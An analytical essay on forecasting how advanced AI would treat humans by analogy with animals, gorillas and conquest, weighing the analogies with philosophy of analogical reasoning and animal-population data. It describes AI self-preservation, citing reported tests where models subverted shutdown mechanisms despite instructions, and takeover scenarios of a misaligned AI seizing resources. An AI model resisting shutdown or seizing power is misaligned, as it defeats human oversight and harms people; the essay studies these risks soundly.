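# Predicting how advanced AI would treat humans from animals, colonised peoples and fiction

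## What do these comparisons claim, and who makes them?

People who try to predict how a very capable artificial intelligence would treat humans often reason from cases in which a stronger party dealt with a weaker one. The most common is the human treatment of animals. Others come from history, where better-armed societies conquered the peoples they met, and from fiction about machines or aliens that outclass humanity. Writers have drawn such comparisons for more than 160 years because nobody has yet observed a machine far more capable than humans in general.

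In its plainest form the argument from animals runs like this:

1. Humans are more intelligent than other animals.
2. Humans treat other animals in a certain way.
3. AI will be more intelligent than humans.
4. So AI will treat humans in that way.

The first problem is in the second line, because humans have no single way of treating animals. They feed dogs from the table, keep pigs in cages and pour concrete over ants' nests, though they are more intelligent than all three. The same form of argument can therefore lead to a comfortable future or a catastrophe, depending on which animal the speaker has in mind. It also depends on the seldom-stated premise that humans treat animals as they do because of the difference in intelligence, rather than because of appetite, affection, dependence or something peculiar to humans.

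### The main versions since 1863

The oldest well-known version, a cheerful-sounding one, comes from Samuel Butler, an English writer who was then farming sheep in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in June 1863, he wrote that humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". They would probably be better off domesticated than wild, he argued, since people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep "on the whole, with great kindness". He also gave a reason unrelated to intelligence, which was that machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Butler did not fully endorse this forecast, however. He ended the letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and when he reworked the passage in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), he had the writer of a treatise against machines attribute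 the argument to complacent opponents and reject it with horror.

Stephen Hawking gave the pessimistic version its most familiar image in 2015, when he answered questions from the public on the website Reddit. The physicist Max Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015) reproduces the answers. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", Hawking wrote. He told readers that they probably didn't hate ants, but if they ran a hydroelectric project and there was an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". He repeated the passage almost word for word in his last book, which is extracted in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). Hawking used the anthill mainly to illustrate his argument that a system very good at reaching its goals is dangerous if those goals differ from ours.

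Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, relies more heavily on comparisons with animals. He writes that humans cage pigs because they like bacon, and that they hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. He then suggests a general rule that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent the superior being may become. His examples don't establish that rule, because they vary in the use humans had for the animal or the inconvenience it caused them, and he offers no comparison in which only the gap in intelligence changes.

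At a technology conference in Austin in June 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that robots would treat humans much as people treat their dogs, and that this would "turn out really good for humans". According to Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, he expected machines to be clever enough to know that they must preserve nature, including humans, and to help humans because humans were the "gods originally". In ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, he adds that smarter machines will "realise they need us". A machine could have any one of these motives without the others. Earlier, in Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak*, he had wondered whether humans would be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on". Elon Musk used the dog comparison as a warning, saying that superintelligent machines would treat people like "pet Labradors".

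The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the largest claim for the comparison. In his book *Homo Deus*, he writes that anyone who wants to know "how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary flesh-and-blood humans" should start with how humans treat "their less intelligent animal cousins". In the fuller passage on the quotation site Quotewise, he concedes that the analogy is imperfect but calls it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine". Harari offers the animal record itself as evidence, whereas Hawking added his ant comparison to an independent argument.

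But Harari's sentence is about cyborgs, which in *Homo Deus* are upgraded people. The review in Prospect (2016) describes a "new super-species" that humans bring about through a mix of genetic manipulation and AI. Beings that began as humans might well keep human appetites and excuses that an AI with a different origin might lack, so the sentence is weaker support for claims about AI than it seems. The reviewer in *Week One* makes the related complaint that Harari never explains why superintelligent beings would behave as humans do, and notes that the warning closes a long plea for vegetarianism.

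Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made the comparison in a 2026 television interview. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) quotes him on an AI that begins "treating humans like we treat any other animal". It accumulates power, consumes critical resources and leaves the world uninhabitable for people, with the excuse "Sorry, it's nothing personal". One of the news anchors added that when she finds an ant in her kitchen, she kills it and puts down poison, though she doesn't hate it. In another interview, Soares said the danger lies in machines that no longer need people because they run their own automated economy. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed that interview from the *New York Post* in *Експерт по AI спря да спестява за пенсия*.

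The advocacy group Rise for Animals uses the forecast in its article to try to change how readers treat animals now. The article also quotes a different argument from Sam Tucker of the organisation Open Paws, who says that humans justify how they treat animals by their superior intelligence and might train AI to think the same way. On Tucker's account AI would mistreat humans because it had learned to from them, whereas on Soares's account it would do so even without learning this from humans. Removing human prejudice from the training material might therefore help with the danger Tucker describes, but it would not stop an AI that would harm humans because it had a use for their land.

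In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, Stock (2026), a biophysicist and philosopher, argues that a superintelligence would have no motive to dispose of humans, though he finds it plausible that within 200 years they might seem like ants to it and that it could dispose of them even inadvertently. He argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space to a wet planet. He also sees humans as servants who need little energy by comparison and already devote their working lives to building power stations, chips and server farms for AI.

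Servants keep their place only while replacing them costs more than keeping them, and Stock himself then describes a century in which people build robots to do everything humans now do. Butler's optimism had a similar limit, because he thought machines would depend on people until they could reproduce without help, which they can do in Soares's scenario. The three men make very different forecasts, but each forecast depends heavily on whether machines need people, and that has little to do with the size of the intelligence gap.

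### Power, care and harm

A forecast that AI will treat humans "like animals" can mean that humans would lose power over their future, that the AI would not care about them, or that they would be harmed. People often switch between these claims as if they were the same.

Having power over another being is separate from caring about it. A pet dog, for example, has no say in where it lives, whether it breeds or when the vet puts it down, however fond its owner is. The "gorilla problem", a phrase for the fact that gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions, also concerns power and leaves open what humans decide. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, hopes for an AI that relates to humans as a mother does to her infant, combining superior capability with care.

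Not caring about a creature here means being indifferent to it, giving its welfare no weight, for or against, in one's goals. Indifference leads to harm when interests conflict. Hawking's engineer has the same attitude to all the ants, but drowns those in the valley and leaves those on the next hill alone. Caring about a creature does not rule out harming it. Eden describes a well-meaning superintelligence that misunderstands what humans value, concludes that a permanent supply of hallucinogenic drugs is best for them, and administers the drugs.

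The public versions line up as follows. "Left open" means that the speaker's remark does not settle the matter.

| Version | Do humans lose power? | Does the AI care about them? | Do they come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | Kind treatment, from dependence | Not while machines need them |
| Hawking, 2015 | Implied | No | Where goals collide |
| Wozniak, June 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |
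| Musk, 2015 | Yes | Left open | Left open |
| Harari, *Homo Deus* | Implied | Left open | Implied by the animal record |
| Soares, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stock, 2026 | Yes, unnoticed | Left open | Unlikely |

Nearly all the agreement among these comparisons is about power. So even strong evidence that AI would be benevolent would answer Hawking's and Soares's concerns about whether it would care for humans, but not the objection that a well-kept pet is still a pet. Evidence that AI could outmanoeuvre humans doesn't show what it would then do.

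### The assumptions about AI

To get from lost power to harm, pessimists usually rely on four ideas from the literature on AI risk. Each has its critics.

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every field. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it was superior only at chess; a superintelligence would have a comparable lead in science, strategy and persuasion. The Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) uses a stricter definition, a hypothetical system "better than the best humans at all tasks". Hawking imagined machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails, but it is unclear how such a gap would be measured. Eden points out that psychologists built IQ tests around human abilities, and that these tests do not help to measure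 animals or machines. He also discusses the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposal to define intelligence relative to an environment, so that one agent can score high in one setting and low in another. If intelligence works that way, ranking ants, humans and AI on a single scale is at best a rough approximation.

A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In a standard example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Eden quotes, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in a superintelligence's goal system. Its top goal becomes making paperclips, and it starts converting the earth into paperclip factories. People still disagree about how likely misalignment is and whether developers can prevent it. According to the Los Angeles Times, Microsoft believes it can build a superintelligence that stays aligned with humans and under their control.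 Soares holds that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care about people at all.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very clever system could still want only paperclips. Hawking made this point when he told a questioner that a designed AI, unlike an evolved creature, "can in principle have any drives or goals". The thesis is about which minds are possible in principle, not how likely companies are to build them. Wozniak's forecast depends on something close to a denial of the thesis, since he expects machines to be so smart that they will *know* they have to keep nature. Some philosophers also reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them.

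*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The paperclip machine would resist being switched off, because it could then make no more paperclips, and it would want metal and energy to make them. Hawking credited the point to the researcher Steve Omohundro and added that it "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away". An AI indifferent to humans could therefore be dangerous, because it would still have a reason to want what they have. Eden, who takes AI risk seriously, cautions in a footnote that Omohundro's argument covers only systems that improve themselves and pursue a measurable utility, under particular conditions such as market competition. Stock's remarks about space imply that the contest over resources would not take place on Earth.

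Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, ran more than 100,000 trials and found that some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told not to. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cites this result in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO* (September 2026). The behaviour looks like self-preservation as a means to finishing a task, but Suleyman leans towards another explanation, that an AI trained to act like a human will probably pick up the human instinct for survival. The result fits both explanations, but they lead to different expectations about how kindly AI would treat humans, because a system that copies one human trait may have copied others.

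### More advanced in what respect?

People who make these comparisons often describe the stronger party as "more advanced". The phrase can refer to intelligence, technology, power or moral development, and its meaning can change partway through an argument without the reader noticing.

Even in the case of humans and animals, intelligence alone does not give one group power over the other. Harari himself, in *Why humans run the world* (2015), says the real difference between humans and other animals is "on the collective level": only humans can cooperate flexibly in large numbers. Bees cooperate in large numbers but cannot change how their society is organised, and chimpanzees cooperate more flexibly but only with individuals they know well. In *Homo Deus*, in a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, he remarks that a banker who can file a lawsuit is far more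 powerful than the fiercest lion. The banker's power depends on other people, because a lawsuit is useless without courts and police. If this is right, line 1 of the argument can be true without explaining why humans rule. It also changes what to look for in AI, because one brilliant system with no access to money, machines or allies might have little power, while many mediocre ones that cooperated well might have a lot.

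European conquerors had better ships and guns than many of the peoples they subdued, but better technology is not evidence of greater intelligence. A comparison with conquest therefore involves groups of equal intelligence, which makes it a poor match for line 3, though perhaps a better one for a world in which AI systems hold the weapons.

Moral development causes the most confusion in these comparisons, mainly among optimists. In his letter, Butler predicts that humans will become "inferior in power" and, in the same sentence, inferior in the "moral quality of self-control", as though the second followed from the first. He imagines machines without jealousy or avarice. Wozniak infers directly from machines being smart that they would respect nature. If the orthogonality thesis is true, and almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, neither inference is safe.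 Pessimists assume that all superior beings would act as humans have, but human conduct may reflect a stage of moral growth that another kind of mind would pass through or never enter.

None of the four senses covers consciousness. Harari argues in *Homo Deus* that intelligence is separating from consciousness, because machines that are not conscious can now play chess and diagnose disease. Suleyman argues in Mint that people extended rights in the past, including to animals, mainly because they recognised a conscious experience like their own in those who gained them. If both are right, an AI could be far ahead of humans in intelligence, technology and power and still lack the consciousness that led humans to treat some animals better.

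## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak?

Butler's horses, Hawking's ants and Wozniak's dogs all appear in arguments of the same form. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha sets it out in three lines, slightly simplified here:

1. The source is like the target in some known respects, P.
2. The source has a further feature, Q.
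3. So the target probably has Q as well, or something like it.

The *source* is the familiar case and the *target* is the unfamiliar one. In the arguments about animals, the source is the relationship between humans and animals, the target is the relationship between AI and humans, P is a large gap in intelligence, and Q is how the more intelligent party treats the other. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument's strength depends on how much the premises support the conclusion.

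The strength of an argument from analogy depends partly on how much the speaker wants to conclude. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew that metal points attracted the fluid and thought they would probably attract lightning too, but he still wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Charles Darwin concluded even less from his analogy. He said that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", and he then checked whether the theory explained a large number of facts.

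Nobody can yet run Franklin's kind of test on a superintelligence. The flooded anthill analogy can by itself support the claim that AI risk is worth studying, but the claim that AI *will* treat us like ants needs much more support.

### Why counting likenesses does not work

John Stuart Mill measured an analogy's strength by the proportion of known properties that two things share. If they agree in nine out of ten, he thought, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in any other. Bartha objects that nobody knows how to count properties. "Humans and AI are both intelligent" could be one likeness or fifty, depending on whether each mental skill counts separately. Lists of properties are also biased, because advocates of an analogy look for likenesses and critics look for differences.

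Some similarities give no support to an argument from analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared rules give us no reason to think that congruent line segments do too.

Bartha (2020) concludes that nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for arguments from analogy, and agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal scheme exists. On Norton's view, each good analogy rests on particular facts about the two cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, as happens on Earth when the sun catches mountain tops, and inferred that the moon had mountains. The inference was good because light and shadow work the same way in both places. The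 equivalent for AI would be a known fact about how powerful agents of every kind treat weaker ones, which is what people are arguing about.

### The link between P and Q

If no general rule exists, there are still useful tests. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed one of the best known in 1966. She puts the source and the target in two columns and sorts their features. The known likenesses are the *positive analogy* and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. Features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target make up the *neutral analogy*, and Q always starts there. (Bartha traces these terms to the economist John Maynard Keynes.)

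Hesse also requires a causal link, within the source, between the likenesses and Q, and that nobody has shown that the target lacks the features essential to that link. Physicists long reasoned about heat as if it were a flowing fluid. Once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, the analogy failed Hesse's standard, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

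Bartha thinks both demands are broadly right but too strict. Franklin knew of no causal connection between his twelve properties and the attraction to points, only a strong correlation, and his argument was still reasonable. Which properties are essential also depends on the conclusion. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) therefore asks for a clearly stated relationship that is "capable of generalization". The person making the argument must say how P and Q are connected in the source. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

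In Eden's example of caged pigs, intelligence explains how people can build the cage, and a taste for bacon explains why they do. An AI might well have the ability, but it has no taste for meat, so anyone who reasons from pigs has to say what other motive it would have. It might want land or energy, but that is a separate claim about the AI's goals, and the speaker has to defend it.

A stricter way to state the link is with what logicians call a determination rule, a list of factors that together determine the answer. If year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history determine what a used car is worth to a certain buyer, then two cars that match on all six must have the same value to that buyer. The gap in intelligence alone does not determine how humans treat animals, so a rule for them would also have to include appetite, affection, usefulness, custom and probably much else.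 The forecaster would then have to show that AI matches humans on every factor. Nobody has such a list, but doctors don't have one either when they test a drug on rats, so rejecting every analogy that fails this standard would be too harsh.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner draws a different contrast, between shared relations and shared surface features. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, "regardless of whether the elements are similar". The animal comparison therefore depends on whether a relation such as "one party controls what the other needs to live" holds in both cases, and an AI's lack of fur or blood does not weaken it. Similarly, a robot's friendly face does not strengthen an analogy between the robot and a friend.

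Gentner's theory ranks analogies by how many interlocking relations match. Bartha objects with an example. Researchers have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Present-day Mars matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does, so by Gentner's ranking the analogy should support life on Mars today more strongly. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars was probably more habitable. A closer match can make the conclusion less likely if the shared factor tends to prevent the outcome.

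### A worked example: the gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the passage that appears in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that human control over other species "is a result of our intelligence". About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage leading to humans, and Russell asks how the gorillas feel about that now. He worries that humans could lose their supremacy and autonomy in the same way, as the economist Edoardo Campanella puts it in the Taipei Times.

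Hesse's sorting looks roughly like this:

| | Gorillas facing humans (source) | Humans facing a superintelligence (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Humans are far better at planning and problem-solving | AI would be far better at nearly everything, by definition |
| Likeness | Humans can use the land gorillas live on | AI could use land and energy that people need |
| Difference | The human lineage arose by accident | People build AI on purpose |
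| Difference | Gorillas could not see humans coming | People can study AI in advance and can decide not to build it |
| Difference | The two are close relatives, with almost 98 percent of their genes in common | AI has no biological kinship with people |
| Unknown | Humans are free of any gorilla control | Would AI be free of human control? |
| Unknown | Humans don't need gorillas | How long would AI need people? |
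| Unknown | Some humans care about gorillas and others don't | Would AI care about people? |

People conclude from this comparison both that the less capable party comes to depend on the more capable one and that the more capable one will not care.

A clear causal link supports the conclusion about dependence. Humans can plan, cooperate and make tools, so they can clear a forest or fence it off, and gorillas can do nothing about either. Whether gorillas survive therefore depends on what humans do. The same link could hold for a superintelligence if its lead over humans included the practical abilities that give humans their power, and if it was free to use them.

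Some critics reject the likeness in the first row. According to Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, fear of a robot takeover rests on a muddled idea of intelligence as a magic potion that humans have more of than animals. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, which he calls "cold comfort" to a species that survives only because humans allow it. This reply succeeds against Kelly because it shows that one party can dominate another without beating it on every dimension, though it leaves open which dimensions an AI would need.

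The conclusion that AI will not care about people has no such link. Gorillas meet poachers, loggers, tourists and rangers, who treat them differently even though the gap in intelligence is about the same each time. The difference must come from what those people want. The table lists what an AI would want as "unknown", and it can't be inferred from the other rows. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't support the happier forecast that AI would look after people as rangers look after gorillas.

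The Slate Star Codex post *Book Review: Human Compatible* notes that Russell argues for a much weaker claim than Bostrom does. Russell needs to show only that if technology keeps advancing, AI will at some point become smarter than people, and that perhaps they should worry about it. The gorilla problem can support a claim this weak.

### Gorillas did not design humans

Design is the most important difference in the table. Campanella writes that humans risk creating a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design". Gorillas did not create humans, even by accident, because the two share a common ancestor. No gorilla ever had the chance to decide what humans would want or to build in a way of stopping them.

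This difference could break the link behind both conclusions. Designers might be able to choose goals that make an AI care about people, or to keep it correctable so that they don't depend on its goodwill. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. The Slate Star Codex review describes a robot that is told to make paperclips and starts turning its owner's dog into them. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A robot with a fixed goal would resist, but Russell's robot would take the lunge as evidence that it had misunderstood what the owner wanted, and would let itself be switched off.

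Yet Russell proposes new machines because he thinks the usual method of design doesn't give people this advantage. Under what he calls the standard model, engineers give a machine a fixed objective, which they can't specify completely and correctly. If he is right, designing the machines helps people only if they know how to align them. The gorilla comparison should therefore seem weaker to people who think alignment will be easy than to people who think nobody knows how to do it, and studying gorillas won't settle which group is right.

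### Choosing a reference class

Some forecasters look at how often something has happened across many past cases rather than rely on a single comparison. They put the new event in a *reference class*, a set of past cases, and ask how those cases usually turned out. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. For example, to guess when you will finish your Christmas shopping, you look up when you finished in earlier years. Taking the inside view would mean imagining this year's shopping trips one by one, which tends to produce overly optimistic estimates.

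The difficulty is that any new event belongs to many classes, and the forecast changes with the class:

| Class | How things usually went | Forecast for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant species | Other species live where the dominant one lets them | Humans lose control of their future | Humans are the only clear member |
| Makers and their products | Products serve their makers, with accidents | AI remains a useful tool, with accidents | No earlier product could outthink its maker |
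| Parents and children | Children overtake their parents and often care for them in old age | AI overtakes humans and looks after them | Children share their parents' biology and grow up depending on them |

All three descriptions of AI are reasonable, since it would be more capable than other beings on Earth, made by people, and in some sense their successor. The table doesn't show which description to use.

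In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, uses another reference class when he cites the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would be left to record it. Among the arguments he thinks hardly worth refuting, Russell includes a similar one, that machines will never kill millions of humans because they never have.

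In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, argues that the outside view is reliable only when the cases are "different draws from the same causal-structural generator". This December's shopping qualifies because the same person with the same habits does it each year. A reader's comment under the essay restates the condition as exchangeability, a term from probability theory. Roughly, cases are exchangeable if shuffling their labels wouldn't change what you expect. Few people would expect the same things after swapping "superintelligence" with "firstborn son" or "steam engine". Almost everyone who argues about AI has some motive for preferring one class of cases over another, and Yudkowsky adds that the method fails most reliably when the forecaster has even the slightest motive of this kind.

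The economist Robin Hanson had used the outside view to forecast the effects of AI, and he disagreed. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argues that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. If a hammer and a mask have the same texture and colours, that likeness is superficial when you want to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but it is what matters when you want to hang them on a wall. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a critic, evidently Hanson, also warns that most inside-view analyses turn out no better than outside views because they leave so much room for bias.

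Hanson's hammer example is a fair correction, and it fits Bartha's view that what counts as essential varies with the argument. But anyone who uses a reference class then has to say what question it is meant to answer and why its shared features matter to that question. "Dominant species" is a sensible class for predicting who ends up with power but a poor one for predicting kindness, partly for the reason given in the gorilla example and partly because a class with only one species in it gives almost no basis for estimating a frequency.

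### Yudkowsky's case against analogy

Yudkowsky complains more broadly that people use analogies to avoid finding out how a thing works. His example is a computer chip, which adds because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder resemble the beads of an abacus. He recommends asking "How does it work inside?" before asking what it resembles. Reasoning about how a thing works can also be repaired when it goes wrong. An engineer can find the faulty step in a chip that makes two and two equal five, but when a prediction based only on resemblance fails, there is no faulty step to find.

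In *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky discusses early flying machines that flapped their wings because birds do, and didn't fly. The Wright brothers looked at birds too, but he is fairly confident that their final calculations did not mention any. He proposes testing a prediction by asking how shocked you could justifiably be if it failed. Astronomers who have tracked the planets for centuries could justifiably be very shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, but someone who expects house prices to rise because they have risen for twenty years could not justifiably be shocked if they fell.

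He accepts that analogy sometimes works. A person who once crossed a river on a fallen log can reasonably push another log across. Mathematicians use analogies constantly, but they can then prove the conclusions they reach this way. He trusts analogy least when the object is complicated and nobody can see inside it, because a single internal difference can outweigh any number of similarities.

The forecasts based on ants and dogs do badly on this test. Someone who had reasoned only from how people treat ants would have no good reason to be surprised by a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, nor would someone who had reasoned only from dogs be entitled to surprise at one that harmed people as a side effect of its projects.

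A bad argument can have a true conclusion, as one of Yudkowsky's own examples shows. His main target in 2008 was the hope that a neural network would become intelligent because it was "just like the human brain". He wrote that you might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and expect it to walk. The leading AI systems are now neural networks. He can still say that they work because of how engineers train them, and that a loose resemblance to brain tissue never guaranteed anything. But someone who trusted the crude analogy would have predicted this better than someone who dismissed it. Similarly, showing that the ant comparison is weak does not show that AI will be safe.

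### Is the comparison with humans simply false?

On Edge, a website where scientists answer an annual question, Shermer writes that most prophecies about AI, cheerful or gloomy, rest on "a false analogy between human nature and computer nature". Natural selection gave humans emotions as shortcuts. We feel hungry instead of computing calories, and jealous instead of calculating how an unfaithful mate would affect our chances of passing on our genes. Nobody has designed such emotions into computers, so he concludes that it will never occur to them to turn on us. He makes the case at greater length in Skeptic, as the first of seven reasons for doubting that AI threatens human existence. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues similarly that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to the urge to dominate.

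In Bartha's terms, Shermer has found a break in the link between being powerful and mistreating the weak. If humans mistreat the weak out of greed, fear or a love of dominance, and AI has none of these, the argument from human mistreatment fails. But sympathy is also an evolved emotion, so if the objection rules out a cruel AI, it also rules out one that loves people as people love their dogs. The AI that remains looks a lot like Hawking's engineer, who floods an anthill without any malice towards the ants.

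Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replies that writers on AI safety are the least likely to make this error, since they constantly warn against projecting human psychology onto machines. Yet in the same article, Torres offers a version of Hawking's ants as a "canonical analogy". The two positions are compatible if the ants are used just to refute the claim that only a hateful being would destroy another. James Barrat, a documentary maker whom Shermer quotes, provides a similar counterexample when he asks whether people consult field mice before ploughing under their dens. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and it needn't resemble AI in any other way. Barrat and Torres go wrong only if they treat it as a forecast of how AI will behave.

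Shermer also relies on analogy. He expects AI to improve in small, manageable steps because cars did, citing the improvements from his 1966 Mustang to his 2014 Ford Flex. Torres answers that AI systems can create better AI systems, whereas cars cannot build better cars. This is a good objection of Bartha's kind because it identifies the particular difference that could stop progress in AI from being gradual. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) similarly reject the argument that nobody made rules for aeroplanes before working out how they would fly. They reply that AI is already in use. They also use an analogy of their own a few pages earlier, comparing waiting for the danger to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

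People who object to other people's analogies keep producing their own, probably because expectations about superintelligence, which nobody has observed, have to come from things people have observed. Archaeologists are in a similar position. When they found odd marks on the necks of Moche clay pots in the Peruvian Andes, they could not ask the potters about them. Present-day potters in Peru use such marks to recognise their own work when several share a kiln, so the archaeologists inferred that the old marks had the same purpose. Bartha says analogy may be the only way to learn about the past in such cases, though some archaeologists dispute this.

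That is a good reason to permit analogies about AI, but it doesn't make any particular one strong. The Moche potters were human beings doing the same job in the same region, and no proposed comparison for AI comes close to that. Philosophers of archaeology such as Adrian Currie and Alison Wylie also recommend combining moderately strong analogies with other kinds of evidence. For AI, that includes theoretical arguments about goals and resources, and experiments on existing systems. Pharmacologists work similarly. In 1934 the researcher Schaumann noticed that a new compound made mice curl their tails into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed correctly that it might also kill pain, but doctors could rely on the guess only after tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people.

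An analogy can mislead researchers who keep it for too long. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and spent years looking for musical patterns in the light that atoms give off. They chose where to look based on the analogy, which quantum mechanics eventually showed was wrong. Researchers who think of AI as an invading species or a child may likewise design experiments that can only detect behaviour that fits their analogy.

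According to textbooks, an argument from analogy grows stronger when several different analogies support the same conclusion. But the analogies have to be separate pieces of evidence. In the comparisons with animals and colonised peoples, the stronger party is always human, and in fiction a human invented it. If all three point to a cruel AI, or to a kind one, the reason may be something about humans rather than about AI.

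## What does the human record with animals show?

Forecasts based on how humans treat dogs, pigs or ants each rely on one part of the human record with animals. The people who make these forecasts rarely say how many animals that part covers, though the numbers differ enormously.

### Farms, pets, laboratories and pests

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every human alive. The total comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Most were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. The total excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. It also excludes fish, because the FAO publishes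 their weight rather than their number. The trade publication Green Queen reports a Sentience Institute estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, and puts that at about 23 billion animals at any one time.

Researchers also compare groups of animals by biomass, the combined weight of their living members. *The global biomass of wild mammals*, a 2023 census, puts livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million and wild marine mammals at 40 million. Wild land mammals weigh only about 20 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, whose researchers carried out the census.

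Domestic dogs together weigh nearly as much as all those wild land mammals, and domestic cats weigh almost twice as much as all African savanna elephants, according to Butler Nature's *For every kilogram of wild land mammal there are over 50 kilograms* (2024). Many of the dogs are strays, so their weight overstates how many animals live the life Wozniak had in mind. Still, Americans alone spend more than $100 billion a year on their pets, which is of the same order as estimates of global spending on nature conservation.

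Laboratories use more than 100 million animals a year, according to published estimates. A laboratory rat gets food, warmth and veterinary care, and the researcher usually kills it when the experiment ends. Pet rats and the sewer rats that people poison belong to the same species, so, as with gorillas, the treatment varies while the gap in intelligence stays the same.

### Wild animals

In 1850 wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million. Marine mammals account for nearly two-thirds of that fall. They went from 130 million tonnes to 40 million because of industrial hunting, mainly in the middle of the 20th century, according to the Weizmann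 Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Whales have recovered only a little in the 40 years since most countries stopped hunting them commercially.

These are rough figures. Critics of the 2023 census used a different method and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that about 85% of that weight comes from ten species and that the method gives implausibly large populations. Even the critics' figure is less than a tenth of the weight of livestock. Estimates for the time before humans spread across the planet are much less certain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* says that the media and campaigners mostly ignore the uncertainty.

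Humans were probably driving species to extinction long before they began farming. More than 178 species of large mammals died out in the Quaternary megafauna extinction, which Ritchie (2021) links to the arrival of humans, though researchers still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. In 2019, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) Red List, the standard record for more recent times, listed 873 extinctions since 1500 (World Economic Forum, *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction*, 2019).

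That count is surely too low, because species can go extinct before anyone describes them. Fräßdorf (2026), in *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*, reports that the species added in July 2026 include three Australian marsupials that scientists first described in 2023, some 60 years or more after anyone last collected a specimen. The IUCN has now assessed 175,909 species and considers nearly three in ten of them (49,505) threatened.

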